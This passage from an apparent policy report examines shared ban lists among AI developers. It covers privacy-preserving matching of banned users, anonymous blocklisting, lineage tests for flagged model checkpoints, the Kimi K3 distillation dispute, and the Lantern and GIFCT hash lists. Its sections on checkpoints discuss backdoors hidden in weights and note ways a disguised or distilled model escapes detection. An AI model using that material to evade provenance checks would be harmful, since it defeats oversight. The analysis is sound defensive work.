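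### Misspelt and changed identifiers

All these protocols compare exact values. "Katherine" and "Catherine" have unrelated hashes, and so do two versions of a phone number if only one includes the country code. Developers can make phone numbers match by agreeing on a format beforehand, but matching different spellings of a name requires an encoding that preserves similarity.

The usual choice is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. The developer splits a name into overlapping pairs of letters, uses several hash functions to map each pair to positions in the row, and sets the bits there to one. Similar names share many pairs and so have many of the same bits set. "Katherine" and "Catherine" each have eight pairs and share seven. Their Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both names, is 14/16, or 0.88. For "Katherine"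 and "Jonathan" it is 4/15, or 0.27. Whoever compares the filters can calculate almost the same scores from the bits and report a match when the score is above a chosen threshold.

But the property that allows approximate matching also helps an attacker. A common surname produces a common pattern of bits, so an attacker with a list of surnames ranked by frequency can start to match patterns to names. *Privacy-preserving Deep Learning based Record Linkage* (2022) notes that attackers can identify individual letter pairs in the same way. Putting several identifiers into one filter was supposed to prevent this, but Kroll and Steinmetzer's *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014) presented an automated attack that used lists of frequent values to reconstruct the original values from such filters. The Australian report concludes that Bloom filters are "not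 a privacy preserving method in their own right".

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter in practice. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) argues that one attack scenario has limited relevance because it requires a plaintext dataset very similar to the encoded one. The paper also describes ways to harden the filters, such as cutting each one in half and combining the halves. However, encoding a whole record in one filter can make matching less accurate.

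Approximate matching also takes a lot of computation. Without some way to narrow the search, checking a million new customers against 11.4 million records requires 11.4 trillion comparisons. The benefit for ban lists may be small, because approximate matching mainly helps when someone has typed a name or address differently. It doesn't help link a banned person's new phone number to the old one. Names are also weak evidence by themselves, as cities were in the earlier example of linkage weights, and a more tolerant comparison produces more false matches.

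### Proving that you are not on the list

Anonymous blocklisting requires users to prove that they are not banned, without identifying themselves. An early scheme, Nymble, relied on two trusted managers. One saw the user's network address and issued a pseudonym, and the other turned the pseudonym into tickets for a particular website. If the website complained about a ticket, the second manager helped it recognise that user's later tickets for the rest of a fixed period, such as a day. The scheme needed little computation, but the managers could identify users by working together, and a banned user could return with a different network address.

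*Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* (Rosenberg, 2024) describes BLAC, a later scheme that removed the managers. The user's device holds a secret key that an identity provider has signed. For each session, the device combines the key with a random number to make a tag, and the service stores the number and the tag. To ban the user, the service adds that pair to a public blocklist. At the next session, the device must give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its key did not produce any tag on the list without revealing the key. A banned user can't produce this proof, and the service never learns any user's identity.

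In BLAC, the proof grows with the list. For four million entries it reaches 549 MiB, which would take about 90 seconds to upload on a 50-megabit connection. SNARKBlock, which Rosenberg helped design, divides the list into chunks, lets the device reuse its proof for each unchanged chunk, and compresses the proofs into one. For the same list, the user sends about 130 KiB. A server can check at least 35 proofs a second with nearly 17 million entries on the list. Rosenberg considers SNARKBlock impractical for real-time chat with a large blocklist, but an AI developer could ask for the proof once per session rather than with every message.

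The device also has to process new bans. Soler, Dafonte and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging*, measured about 18 seconds of computing for each chunk of 1,024 additions in SNARKBlock, and 0.39 seconds for each single addition in ALPACA, a newer scheme. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, every customer's device would need roughly 18 minutes of computing a day with SNARKBlock and nearly seven hours with ALPACA. A list restricted to serious bans would need far less computing.

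*ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival scheme, argues that ALPACA and SNARKBlock also handle corrections poorly. It says that ALPACA can mark a ban as lifted but never delete it, and that removing one entry from SNARKBlock forces all users to regenerate their proofs. The second objection seems overstated, because SNARKBlock divides its list into chunks so that users can keep their proofs for the chunks that haven't changed. But redoing even one chunk takes 18 seconds, so if Anthropic's roughly 230 successful appeals a day each fell in a different chunk, every user could need more than an hour of computing a day.

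Soler and colleagues propose a scheme that comes closer to a shared list for AI developers. Each service keeps its own blocklist and decides which other services' lists to honour. A user has one fixed pseudonym at each service, and no service can link it to the pseudonyms used elsewhere. To join, the user proves that none of their pseudonyms is on any of the honoured lists. Users don't have to process new bans, and the computation needed depends mainly on the number of lists. Proving absence from 100 lists took about 15 seconds, so doing the same for the lists of five other developers might take around a second.

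Unlike BLAC, the fixed pseudonym also lets a service link a user's sessions, which some defences need. Brown and colleagues' defence against covert misuse, for example, relies on a history of each user's suspicious requests. But any of these schemes would make a police referral harder, because a developer that found a credible threat could not get a name from the credential to pass on. The anonymity also protects paying customers less, because the developer or its payment company usually holds their card details.

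*zk-promises*, a newer framework, lets a service update an anonymous user's record long after the offense, for example by lowering a reputation score. Rosenberg, who worked on it too, reports that a reputation proof takes less than a second and that the framework supports temporary bans, which would suit grounds for banning that expire. Deng and colleagues object that it places a heavy load on users' devices and handles frequent updates poorly.

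### One credential per person

All the schemes after Nymble assume that a person can't easily obtain a second signed credential. Soler and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave it to the identity provider to ensure. If it fails, a banned person can get a new credential and truthfully prove that it is on no list. SNARKBlock lets each service choose which identity providers to accept, and Rosenberg's examples range from verification of a real-world identity to a CAPTCHA, which would hardly slow down a reseller with 20,000 accounts.

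*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), co-written by researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposes credentials that would let people show online services that they are human without disclosing who they are. An issuer gives each person only one credential, which produces a different pseudonym for each service. A service's ban would therefore still apply if the person opened a new account there. A second developer would see a different pseudonym and would not learn of the ban unless it also used something like Soler and colleagues' scheme.

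Issuers need a way to tell whether they have already given someone a credential. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes existing systems that scan irises or rely on other members to vouch for a newcomer. Issuers could also use government documents. Rosenberg's thesis includes a method for turning an existing passport into an anonymous credential without the issuing government's help, and proving something about the holder takes less than 150 milliseconds.

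The cryptography therefore takes little computing, and the main difficulty is enrolment. People who have no passport, or who refuse an iris scan, could lose access to services that require a credential. If there are several issuers, a person may be able to get a credential from each, but a single issuer would have great power over who can go online. The cryptography also does not stop people from selling or lending their credentials. A reseller could pay thousands of strangers for theirs, though this would cost more than opening thousands of email accounts.

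### Central database, pairwise queries or an intermediary

Developers that wanted to compare bans would also have to decide whether to put their records in a central database, query one another directly with PSI, or send encoded records to an intermediary that does the matching.

| | Central database | Pairwise queries | Trusted intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the identifiers | The operator, and members as far as the rules allow | Each member sees only its own and any matches | Members see their own and any matches, while the intermediary sees encoded values |
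| Connections for 6 members (for 20) | 6 (20) | 15 (190) | 6 (20) |
| Approximate matching | Easy | Difficult | Possible with Bloom filters, at a cost in privacy |
| Limits on guessing | The operator sets one limit for everyone | Each member has to limit the others | The intermediary sets one limit for everyone |
| Correcting a record | Change one entry | The original developer changes its own list | Replace one encoded entry |
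| Worst failure | A breach exposes everyone on the list | A member guesses its way through another's list | The intermediary colludes with a member to decode entries |

In all three designs, someone still has to notify developers that acted on a record before it was corrected. Whether the law treats hashed or encoded identifiers as personal data is a separate question.

An intermediary can hold the key for a keyed hash without seeing any phone numbers. A member hashes a phone number and raises the hash to a random exponent before sending it. The intermediary raises the result to its secret key, and the member then reverses its own exponent. This leaves the hash raised to the key alone, which is the same for every member that enters that number. The intermediary can limit how many entries each member submits, but members have to trust it not to use the key to guess phone numbers.

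Pairwise queries seem the best choice for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and a short list of serious bans, since 15 connections are manageable and nobody has to hold all the records. With 20 or more members, an intermediary would be easier to run. A central database makes sense mainly if human reviewers need to compare full records, for example to decide whether two similar names belong to one person.

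It is unclear whether any AI developer uses these methods for bans. Researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to the personhood proposal, which shows some interest in the subject but doesn't commit either company to using such credentials.

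## Tests for recognising a flagged model checkpoint

A file hash identifies an exact copy of a flagged checkpoint almost perfectly, but it won't match if the file has changed at all. Lineage tests, which check whether one model derives from another, can recognise many altered copies, but they need more access to the models. Lineage tests that compare weights also generally miss a model trained only on another model's outputs. No public source describes a list of flagged checkpoints that AI developers share.

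### Reasons for flagging a checkpoint

An organisation might flag a checkpoint because the file contains malicious code, somebody trained a backdoor into the model, people use it for abuse, somebody stole it, or its developer withdrew it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

| Reason | Evidence needed | Likely response | Do altered copies belong on the list too? |
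|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | The code, and what it does when a user loads the file | Remove the file and warn everyone who downloaded it | Only if they still contain the code |
| Backdoor | A trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour | Remove the model and warn people who built on it | Usually |
| Abusive purpose | Sample outputs, training images or the uploader's description | Remove the model and consider banning the uploader | Usually |
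| Stolen weights | A match with the owner's private copy | Remove the model at the owner's request and perhaps involve the police | Yes |
| Withdrawal | A notice from the developer that gives the reason | Depends on the reason | Depends on the reason |

Some older file formats, including Python's pickle format, can hold program code that runs when a user loads the model. Copying the weights into a format that stores only numbers leaves this code out. A lineage test would correctly match the clean copy to the infected file, but a website that removed the copy because of the match would be removing a harmless file. A backdoor, however, is in the weights, so it survives a change of format and may survive further training.

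Theft of model weights is hard to prove because the owner can't publish the original for comparison. The owner would have to run the test privately or trust somebody else with both copies. A developer might withdraw a model because it is dangerous or because a newer version has replaced it, so withdrawals need an explanation, just as bans do.

### File hashes and small changes

SHA-256, the hash function that Civitai uses, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. A file containing only the word "hello" has a hash that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit of the file, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash by accident that a website can ignore the possibility. It can also check an upload's hash against millions of records almost instantly.

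However, people often change model files for ordinary reasons. One is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Suppose a tiny model has the weights 0.137, −0.482 and 0.905, and somebody rounds them to 0.1, −0.5 and 0.9. The model may behave much as before, but its hash will be different. Further training also changes the weights, and therefore the hash. Converting a model to another file format can change the hash even if every weight stays the same, because other bytes in the file differ.

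A website could partly solve this by hashing each block of weights separately and ignoring the rest of the file. This would catch a copy with a new description or file layout, but not one that somebody had quantised or trained further. The website needs a measure of similarity to recognise those copies.

### Comparing weights

A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as one long vector and compares the vectors' directions. For vectors *a* and *b*, it is *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the three weights above and their rounded versions, it is 0.999, even though the hashes have nothing in common.

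HuRef, an early method of this kind, identifies a language model's base model from the direction of its weights. It relies on that direction staying stable after initial training (*ImF*, 2025). Two unrelated vectors of a million random weights typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.001 of zero, so a value of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a connection. Comparisons of real models need some corrections because certain weights start near the same value in every model.

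*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) puts such comparisons on a firmer statistical basis by testing the hypothesis that two models began from separate random starting weights. If they did, the first hidden unit (one of the small components that make up a layer) in one model should be no more likely to resemble the first in the other than the fifth or the fiftieth. The test therefore compares the models' similarity before and after shuffling the units of one of them.

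In the example below, each model has four units, and each unit has one weight. Multiplying the paired weights and adding the products gives a simple similarity score.

| Unit | Flagged model | Suspect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.42 |
| Total | | | 1.40 |

Four units can be arranged in 24 orders. The actual order scores highest, and the next best scores 1.37. If the models were independent, the actual order would score highest only once in 24 times. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, is therefore 1/24, or about 4%. Real layers have thousands of units, so the test compares the actual order with a random sample of orders instead. If the actual order beats 999 random ones, the p-value is 1/1,000.

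*Independence Tests for Language Models* applied its tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. The tests also worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). This seems to conflict with *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey that calls weight-based fingerprints vulnerable to fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some weights) and merging (combining several models' weights). The difference may partly depend on what a test requires, because heavy fine-tuning can push a model below a fixed similarity threshold while leaving it far more similar to its parent than would be expected by chance.

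As with records of banned users, false matches increase with the number of comparisons. A hosting website that compared 10,000 new uploads a day with 1,000 flagged checkpoints would need a p-value threshold of one in ten million to limit false matches to about one a day. Combining evidence from many layers can produce p-values that small.

The exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the models are built and trained, and someone who deliberately disguises a model can break the comparison. For that case, the same work offers another test, which uses the models' internal activity to match their corresponding units. This test also works when the architecture has changed, and it can locate a single component that two models share. Its results aren't exact p-values, although in experiments they behaved as if they were.

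A match on either test is equally consistent with the suspect model deriving from the flagged one, the flagged one deriving from the suspect, or both deriving from a third model.

### Innocent relatives of a flagged model

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a few popular base models. If one of these versions has a backdoor, a lineage test will match it to thousands of harmless models with the same base.

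The cosine similarity between two models' weights can be higher for a flagged model and an innocent one fine-tuned from the same base than for the flagged model and its own quantised copy. Suppose the base model's weights form a vector of length 100, and each fine-tuned version adds a change of length 2 in its own unrelated direction. The similarity between the flagged version and an innocent one is then 100²/(100² + 2²), or 0.9996. If somebody quantises the flagged version, adding rounding errors of length 4.5, the copy's similarity to the original is 0.999.

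A website that has the base model can correct for this by subtracting the base model's weights from both checkpoints and comparing only the changes. The similarity between the flagged and innocent versions then falls to about zero, while the quantised copy still scores 2/√(2² + 4.5²), or about 0.41, which is far above chance across millions of weights. A useful record of a flagged checkpoint would therefore name its base model or include a fingerprint of the changes.

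*modelDNA* (2026), a tool that compares fingerprints made from a sample of each model's weights, shows how much test results depend on the choice of test cases. Its main evaluation on real models used 13 models with known parents and 107 incorrect pairings. The incorrect pairings excluded close relatives, such as Zephyr and a later version of its parent, Mistral, because they share ancestry. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for ancestry, but these close relatives would cause false matches on a list of flagged checkpoints.

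The sample is also small. A tool that made no mistakes on 107 unrelated pairs could still falsely match nearly 3% of such pairs in general, and one that recognised all 13 relatives could still miss about 20% of relatives. These figures are 95% confidence limits, treating the pairs as independent. On a separate set of artificial models, the tool had an AUC of 1.0 and no false matches. The developers refuse to release a version that matches any independent pair in that set, because they consider a false accusation of copying a defamation risk.

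*modelDNA* is meant to abstain on quantised copies, and its main evaluation excludes them. Abstaining is better than making a false accusation, but on a hosting website, a quantised copy of a flagged checkpoint would stay online unless somebody reviewed the abstentions.

### Comparing internal representations

Another approach runs both models on the same inputs and compares the numbers inside them. *REEF* (2024) does this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA measures how similarly the model represents every pair of inputs, and then compares the two sets of similarities. Suppose both models represent two questions about cooking in nearly the same way and a question about chemistry very differently. CKA will be high even if the models use different units to do it. If *X* and *Y* are tables of the models' activity, with a row for each input and each column adjusted to average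 zero, the usual linear version is:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the units. According to *ImF*, REEF can withstand repeated fine-tuning, pruning, merging and reordering of a model's units. The tester needs to run both models and read their internal activity, which is possible with a downloaded checkpoint but not through an ordinary chatbot.

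Two independent models may also represent inputs similarly because they learned from similar text. A high CKA score therefore means little until the tester knows how high unrelated models score. Merged models are harder to test because people usually merge versions of the same base model. A test may easily identify the base without showing whether a flagged version was part of the merge.

### Fingerprints implanted before release

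A developer can also train a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably derives from the developer's model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced such a method and reported that the fingerprint did not harm the model's general performance and survived extensive fine-tuning.

The tester only has to send the secret prompts and count the expected answers. If an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each of ten prompts, its chance of giving three or more expected answers is about one in eight million. But the developer must fix the prompts and answers in advance. Otherwise it could search for odd answers that a rival's model already gives and claim them as a fingerprint. Russinovich and Salem's Chain & Hash method uses cryptography to choose the secret answers.

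*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) uses a text description to generate the weight changes that add a fingerprint to a model. In tests, the fingerprints remained effective after quantisation, and most models kept them after fine-tuning on two public datasets, one of general instructions and the other of medical conversations. These results suggest that the fingerprints can survive ordinary changes, but they are weaker evidence that the fingerprints would survive removal attempts by somebody who knows the model may have one.

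*ImF* identifies a general weakness in implanted fingerprints, which is that the secret prompt and its answer often have little to do with each other and so stand out from normal conversation. The prompts also become less useful as more people learn them. Developers sharing a list would have to either give the prompts to every member or rely on one trusted organisation to do the testing, and the operator of a suspect service could see the prompts each time somebody used them.

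Implanted fingerprints are best suited to identifying stolen weights, because the owner could add one before the theft. They are useless for most abusive models, whose makers have no reason to add one. An implanted fingerprint is also technically a backdoor, so a website that scans for backdoors might flag a model that its developer had fingerprinted to protect it.

### Tests on outputs

If a suspect model is available only through a chatbot or programming interface, and nobody implanted a fingerprint, the tester can compare its ordinary answers with those of the flagged model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that relies on fine-tuning usually changing a model only slightly. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the flagged model and several unrelated control models, and counts how often the suspect's answers match those of each other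 model. The suspect is judged to derive from the flagged model only if it matches that model significantly more often than it matches any control.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the flagged model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. If the two counts are treated as separate samples, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 7,000 tests. But if another control agrees on 600 prompts, chance would produce a gap of 20 or more about 18% of the time, and the test is inconclusive. The result can therefore depend on the choice of controls. If the tester leaves out the suspect's real parent, a model from the same family may be mistaken for it.

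*Stemma* (2026) allows for differences in how a company sets up the same model for its users. The tester needs only text from the suspect model, but must have the source model's scores for each possible next word or word fragment. The method assumes that the suspect model's operator does not know the test prompts and has not adapted the service to evade them. That is a fair assumption when checking an ordinary product, but not when looking for someone hiding a stolen model.

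The table summarises how each method is likely to perform. "Usually" means against ordinary changes, not deliberate disguise.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Finds a quantised copy? | Finds a fine-tuned copy? | Finds a distilled model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file or its hash | No | No | No |
| Weight comparison | The weights | Sometimes, though some tools abstain | Usually | No |
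| Internal representations | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model | Probably | Usually | Uncertain |
| Implanted fingerprint | Ability to send prompts | Usually | Usually | Probably not |
| Output comparison | Ability to send prompts | Usually | Usually | Sometimes, but it may not show how the similarity arose |

### Why a distilled model escapes weight comparison

A developer that distils a model usually starts with its own weights and trains them until the new model (the student) gives answers like those of the original (the teacher). Very different weights can produce similar answers, so the student's weights need not resemble the teacher's. An independence test would correctly show that the two models started separately. The exception is a student that began as a trimmed copy of the teacher, because it would still share some of the teacher's weights.

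*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven lineage methods and counts a suspect model as a true relative only if it inherits weights. Matching a distilled student to its teacher therefore counts as an error. Its benchmark of small language models has 21 related pairs and 24 that it counts as unrelated, only three of which involve distilled students. A method that ranked all three above every true relative, but made no other errors, would still have an AUC of 0.875, so a good overall score shows little about how a method handles distillation.

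A shared list would have to define its entries carefully. A model distilled from another model's outputs would not belong on a list of stolen weights. It might belong on a list of models built by breaking another company's terms, but comparing weights would not identify it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also claimed that the company had built a platform for switching between "multiple methods of access" to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The Treasury secretary said he was considering sanctions, and the Chinese embassy called the claims "entirely unfounded", according to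 The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence.

Most of the evidence outsiders could examine came from K3's answers. A widely shared screenshot showed the model calling itself Claude. An analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but it doesn't show that they came from Fable rather than an older Claude model, or that Moonshot collected them itself. Claude's answers appear on public websites, and companies can buy them. The Free Press Journal's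 *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic accused another Chinese company, SenseTime, of training on Claude transcripts from outside data vendors.

Later allegations gave more detail about requests to American models. A US intelligence advisory named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and listed the models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In September Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, of all the misuse cases it covers, only one case of illicit distillation involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This is consistent with Kratsios's claim but far from confirming it. China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of industrial-scale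 distillation had "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some Kimi users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as its own. If true, this also complicates the evidence from K3's answers, because an answer from Moonshot's service that identified itself as Claude might have come from Claude. A tester could rule this out by independently running K3's weights, which Moonshot had promised to publish on 27 July.

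With those weights, Anthropic could privately check whether K3 contained any of Fable's weights. But the White House did not accuse Moonshot of stealing weights, and finding that the models were independent would not refute the accusation of distillation. Comparing outputs would be more relevant. If K3's outputs resembled Fable's much more closely than those of older Claude models and other developers' models, that would support Kratsios's claim. The test would need a control model that had never learned from Claude's outputs, which may be hard to find.

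Even a clear test result could not show that Moonshot used false accounts, because a model's behaviour does not reveal how its developer obtained the training data. Account records could show what Moonshot requested, but not what it used for training. The two kinds of evidence would be much stronger together, for example if K3 reproduced unusual answers that Anthropic had sent only to accounts it linked to Moonshot. No such evidence appears to be public.

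A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to distil. This claim is unverified, and even if it is true, Moonshot could have added Fable's outputs in the last weeks of training. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably trained on some of Claude's outputs, but it is unknown whether Fable's outputs contributed much to K3.

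### What hosting websites do

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and for suspicious code in pickle files. It also supports safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. These precautions protect against malicious code but not against backdoors, which can be contained entirely in a model's weights.

Developers can also sign a model by computing hashes of its files and signing them with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can then use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the files since. A signature shows who published a model but doesn't show that the model is safe. It is most useful against impostors who upload an altered version of a well-known model. Makers of abusive models don't need to sign them, so a website that wants to exclude those models still needs a list of which ones to remove.

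The models that users copied from Civitai to Hugging Face are the best-documented example of how a shared list of flagged checkpoints could work. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai attributed its ban on models of real people in May 2025 partly to new regulation in the United States and Europe, and was also under pressure from payment processors. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had counted more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to produce images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai.

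Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed their models. Other users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and some shared software for uploading them in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the 5,000 or so that 404 Media found on Hugging Face were at most about a tenth of the total. That count would not include copies hosted elsewhere or copies with hashes that 404 Media did not have.

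The archivists had also built a searchable index. A visitor could enter a deleted model's name, old link or SHA-256 hash and find the copies on Hugging Face. This index was better than any list of deleted models that Hugging Face was publicly known to use.

Exact matching worked well in this case because the archivists wanted faithful copies. If websites blocked files by hash, some uploaders would probably alter their files. The lineage tests described here might then help, but researchers developed them mostly for language models. Many image models of real people are LoRA files, small sets of weight changes that users add to a much larger base model, and the published results may not apply to them.

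Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* criticised Hugging Face for hosting the models even though its executives had called non-consensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in an article. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the models.

Child-protection organisations already distribute hashes of illegal images and videos, and the same systems could carry hashes of model files, but it is unclear whether any do. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers poisoned training data and other vulnerabilities, so its members could probably warn one another about a checkpoint with a backdoor. But the Forum has not described a common list of such checkpoints, and the websites where most people download models are not members. Two companies could share a list without announcing it. The closest thing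 to a public shared list of flagged checkpoints is the Zurich researchers' spreadsheet of models that Civitai deleted.

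## What shared lists in other fields have recorded and missed

Audits of two American lists with mandatory reporting, one of criminal records and one of doctors, found that many required entries never arrived. Internet companies run two voluntary lists, one for child abuse material and one for terrorist material. Published figures show how much members share, but no outside audit appears to have measured what these lists miss. Some AI developers already belong to these schemes.

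### Lantern

Lantern is a program that companies use to share information about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched it in 2023. Each entry is a "signal", such as the hash of a known abuse image, a link to a page hosting such images, or the details of an account used to groom a child. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, companies shared 983,602 signals that year, including 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes, and 32,729 keywords or prompts for AI models. Only 6,941 signals, about 0.7%, were pieces of account information, the part of Lantern that most resembles a list of banned users.

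Joining Lantern is voluntary, but companies have to pass a review and sign a legal agreement. Of the 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025, 15 had shared signals during the year. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but not send them. Lantern had 35 participants by June 2026, and the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among them. The payments company Block (2024) named Google, Meta and Microsoft as participants when it joined. Stability AI, which makes image generators, has announced that it joined the Tech Coalition, but a company can belong to the coalition without taking part in Lantern.

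It is unclear whether any of these companies uses Lantern to report people who misuse its AI models. Google, Meta and Microsoft also run video, social and gaming services, and Microsoft acted against Xbox accounts in one of the coalition's case studies. Social media companies supplied all 5,641 signals about AI-generated material in 2025. The most common signals were links to services that undress people in photographs. For 2026, the coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI products and to start a working group for them.

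Matching is mostly manual. Before uploading a signal, an employee has to review the case and label it from a common list. Companies that receive the signal must investigate for themselves, and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules. In 2025, five companies connected their software directly to the database, 22 used its user interface, and four did not yet have access. Signals about children who appear to have abused other children are especially sensitive, so the coalition shares them only with the company directly concerned.

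In one case, information shared through Lantern exposed ban evasion. Meta found a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into producing sexual images, and it shared web addresses and Discord account names. Roblox used these to find other accounts linked to a user it had previously banned for child exploitation content. The ban and the newly found accounts were both on Roblox, although the new information came from Meta.

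Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals (elsewhere the Tech Coalition gives 31,485), along with 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 images, videos and other pieces of content. These counts exclude actions by the company that sent the signal. The account total was 69% lower than the 102,082 in the coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, even though nearly twice as many companies contributed regularly.

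The drop may mean that Lantern became less effective against accounts, or only that companies counted results differently. Companies report outcomes voluntarily, and the coalition attributes changes between years partly to changes in how companies process signals and count results. But it also acknowledges that companies shared less account information than the year before, some signals concern old activity the recipient has already dealt with, and offenders have learned to avoid detection.

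Readers also can't calculate a success rate from the figures, because one signal can expose a whole network and the coalition doesn't report how many signals led to no match or to a wrong one. Information from Meta, for example, led Block to 18 connected accounts on its payment service. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, but the coalition keeps only the date and type of a deleted signal, so nobody can tell from its records which were mistakes and which had merely expired. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch, recommended investigating outside audits and access for trusted researchers as the programme matured.

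### The counter-terrorism hash database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit whose members are technology companies. Its database held about 2.4 million hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). These hashes represented about 408,000 distinct items, of which 329,000 were images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. The database contains no information about users, so it is a better model for a list of flagged checkpoints than for a list of banned people.

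The criteria for adding material have widened. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers had filmed of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. Most hashes now have a label describing the type of behaviour, and about three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Judging whether material glorifies terrorism depends more on context than judging whether it comes from a sanctioned group. GIFCT says it sets its thresholds where members broadly agree, since companies define terrorism differently.

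Members can choose whether to add hashes. To join GIFCT, a company needs, among other things, a public ban on terrorist activity, a way for users to appeal, and regular transparency reports. It must then sign a separate agreement to use the database. GIFCT lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that are connected to the database or in the process of connecting. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but is not on that list. X, one of GIFCT's founders, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

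Participating platforms check the hash of each upload against the database. GIFCT describes a process in which a human reviewer checks each matching file and applies the platform's own rules.

The number of hashes is a poor measure of how much distinct material the database covers. It grew by about 123,500 in 2025, yet GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) had already given the number of distinct items as 408,000. Many of the new hashes may have been for altered copies of known items, deletions may have offset the additions, or GIFCT may have reused the old figure. Individual attacks also have very different totals, with 119,764 hashes for one in Udaipur, India, and three for one in Louisville, Kentucky.

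People often worry that one member's mistake in such a database can spread to the others. BSR raised this problem in its assessment of Lantern. A signal loses context when it passes to another company, and a user can suffer more if several companies act on the same error. For example, one platform might hash an attacker's video that a news programme had also broadcast. Another platform could then match the broadcast to that entry without knowing why the first had added it.

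GIFCT replies that adding a hash never triggers automatic action on another member's platform. Each member makes its own decision, can comment on other members' entries, and can remove its own entries. This is a good answer to the claim that a single error automatically deletes material everywhere, but a weaker one to the worry that reviewers will trust another company's label. Each member also decides how it uses the database, and GIFCT does not report how often reviewers reject a match.

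Members' feedback provides little evidence that the entries are accurate. Only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025, and although most of it agreed with the entry, members chose which entries to comment on. Privacy rules also limit how long a member can keep the original file. Once the file is gone, the member may delete the hash, and if it leaves the hash in place, it can no longer check whether the entry was right. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes a working group that proposed ways to improve accuracy and transparency, which GIFCT planned to adopt during 2025.

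The published totals don't show how much material members removed because of the database, or what share of terrorist material online it covers.

### Firearm background checks

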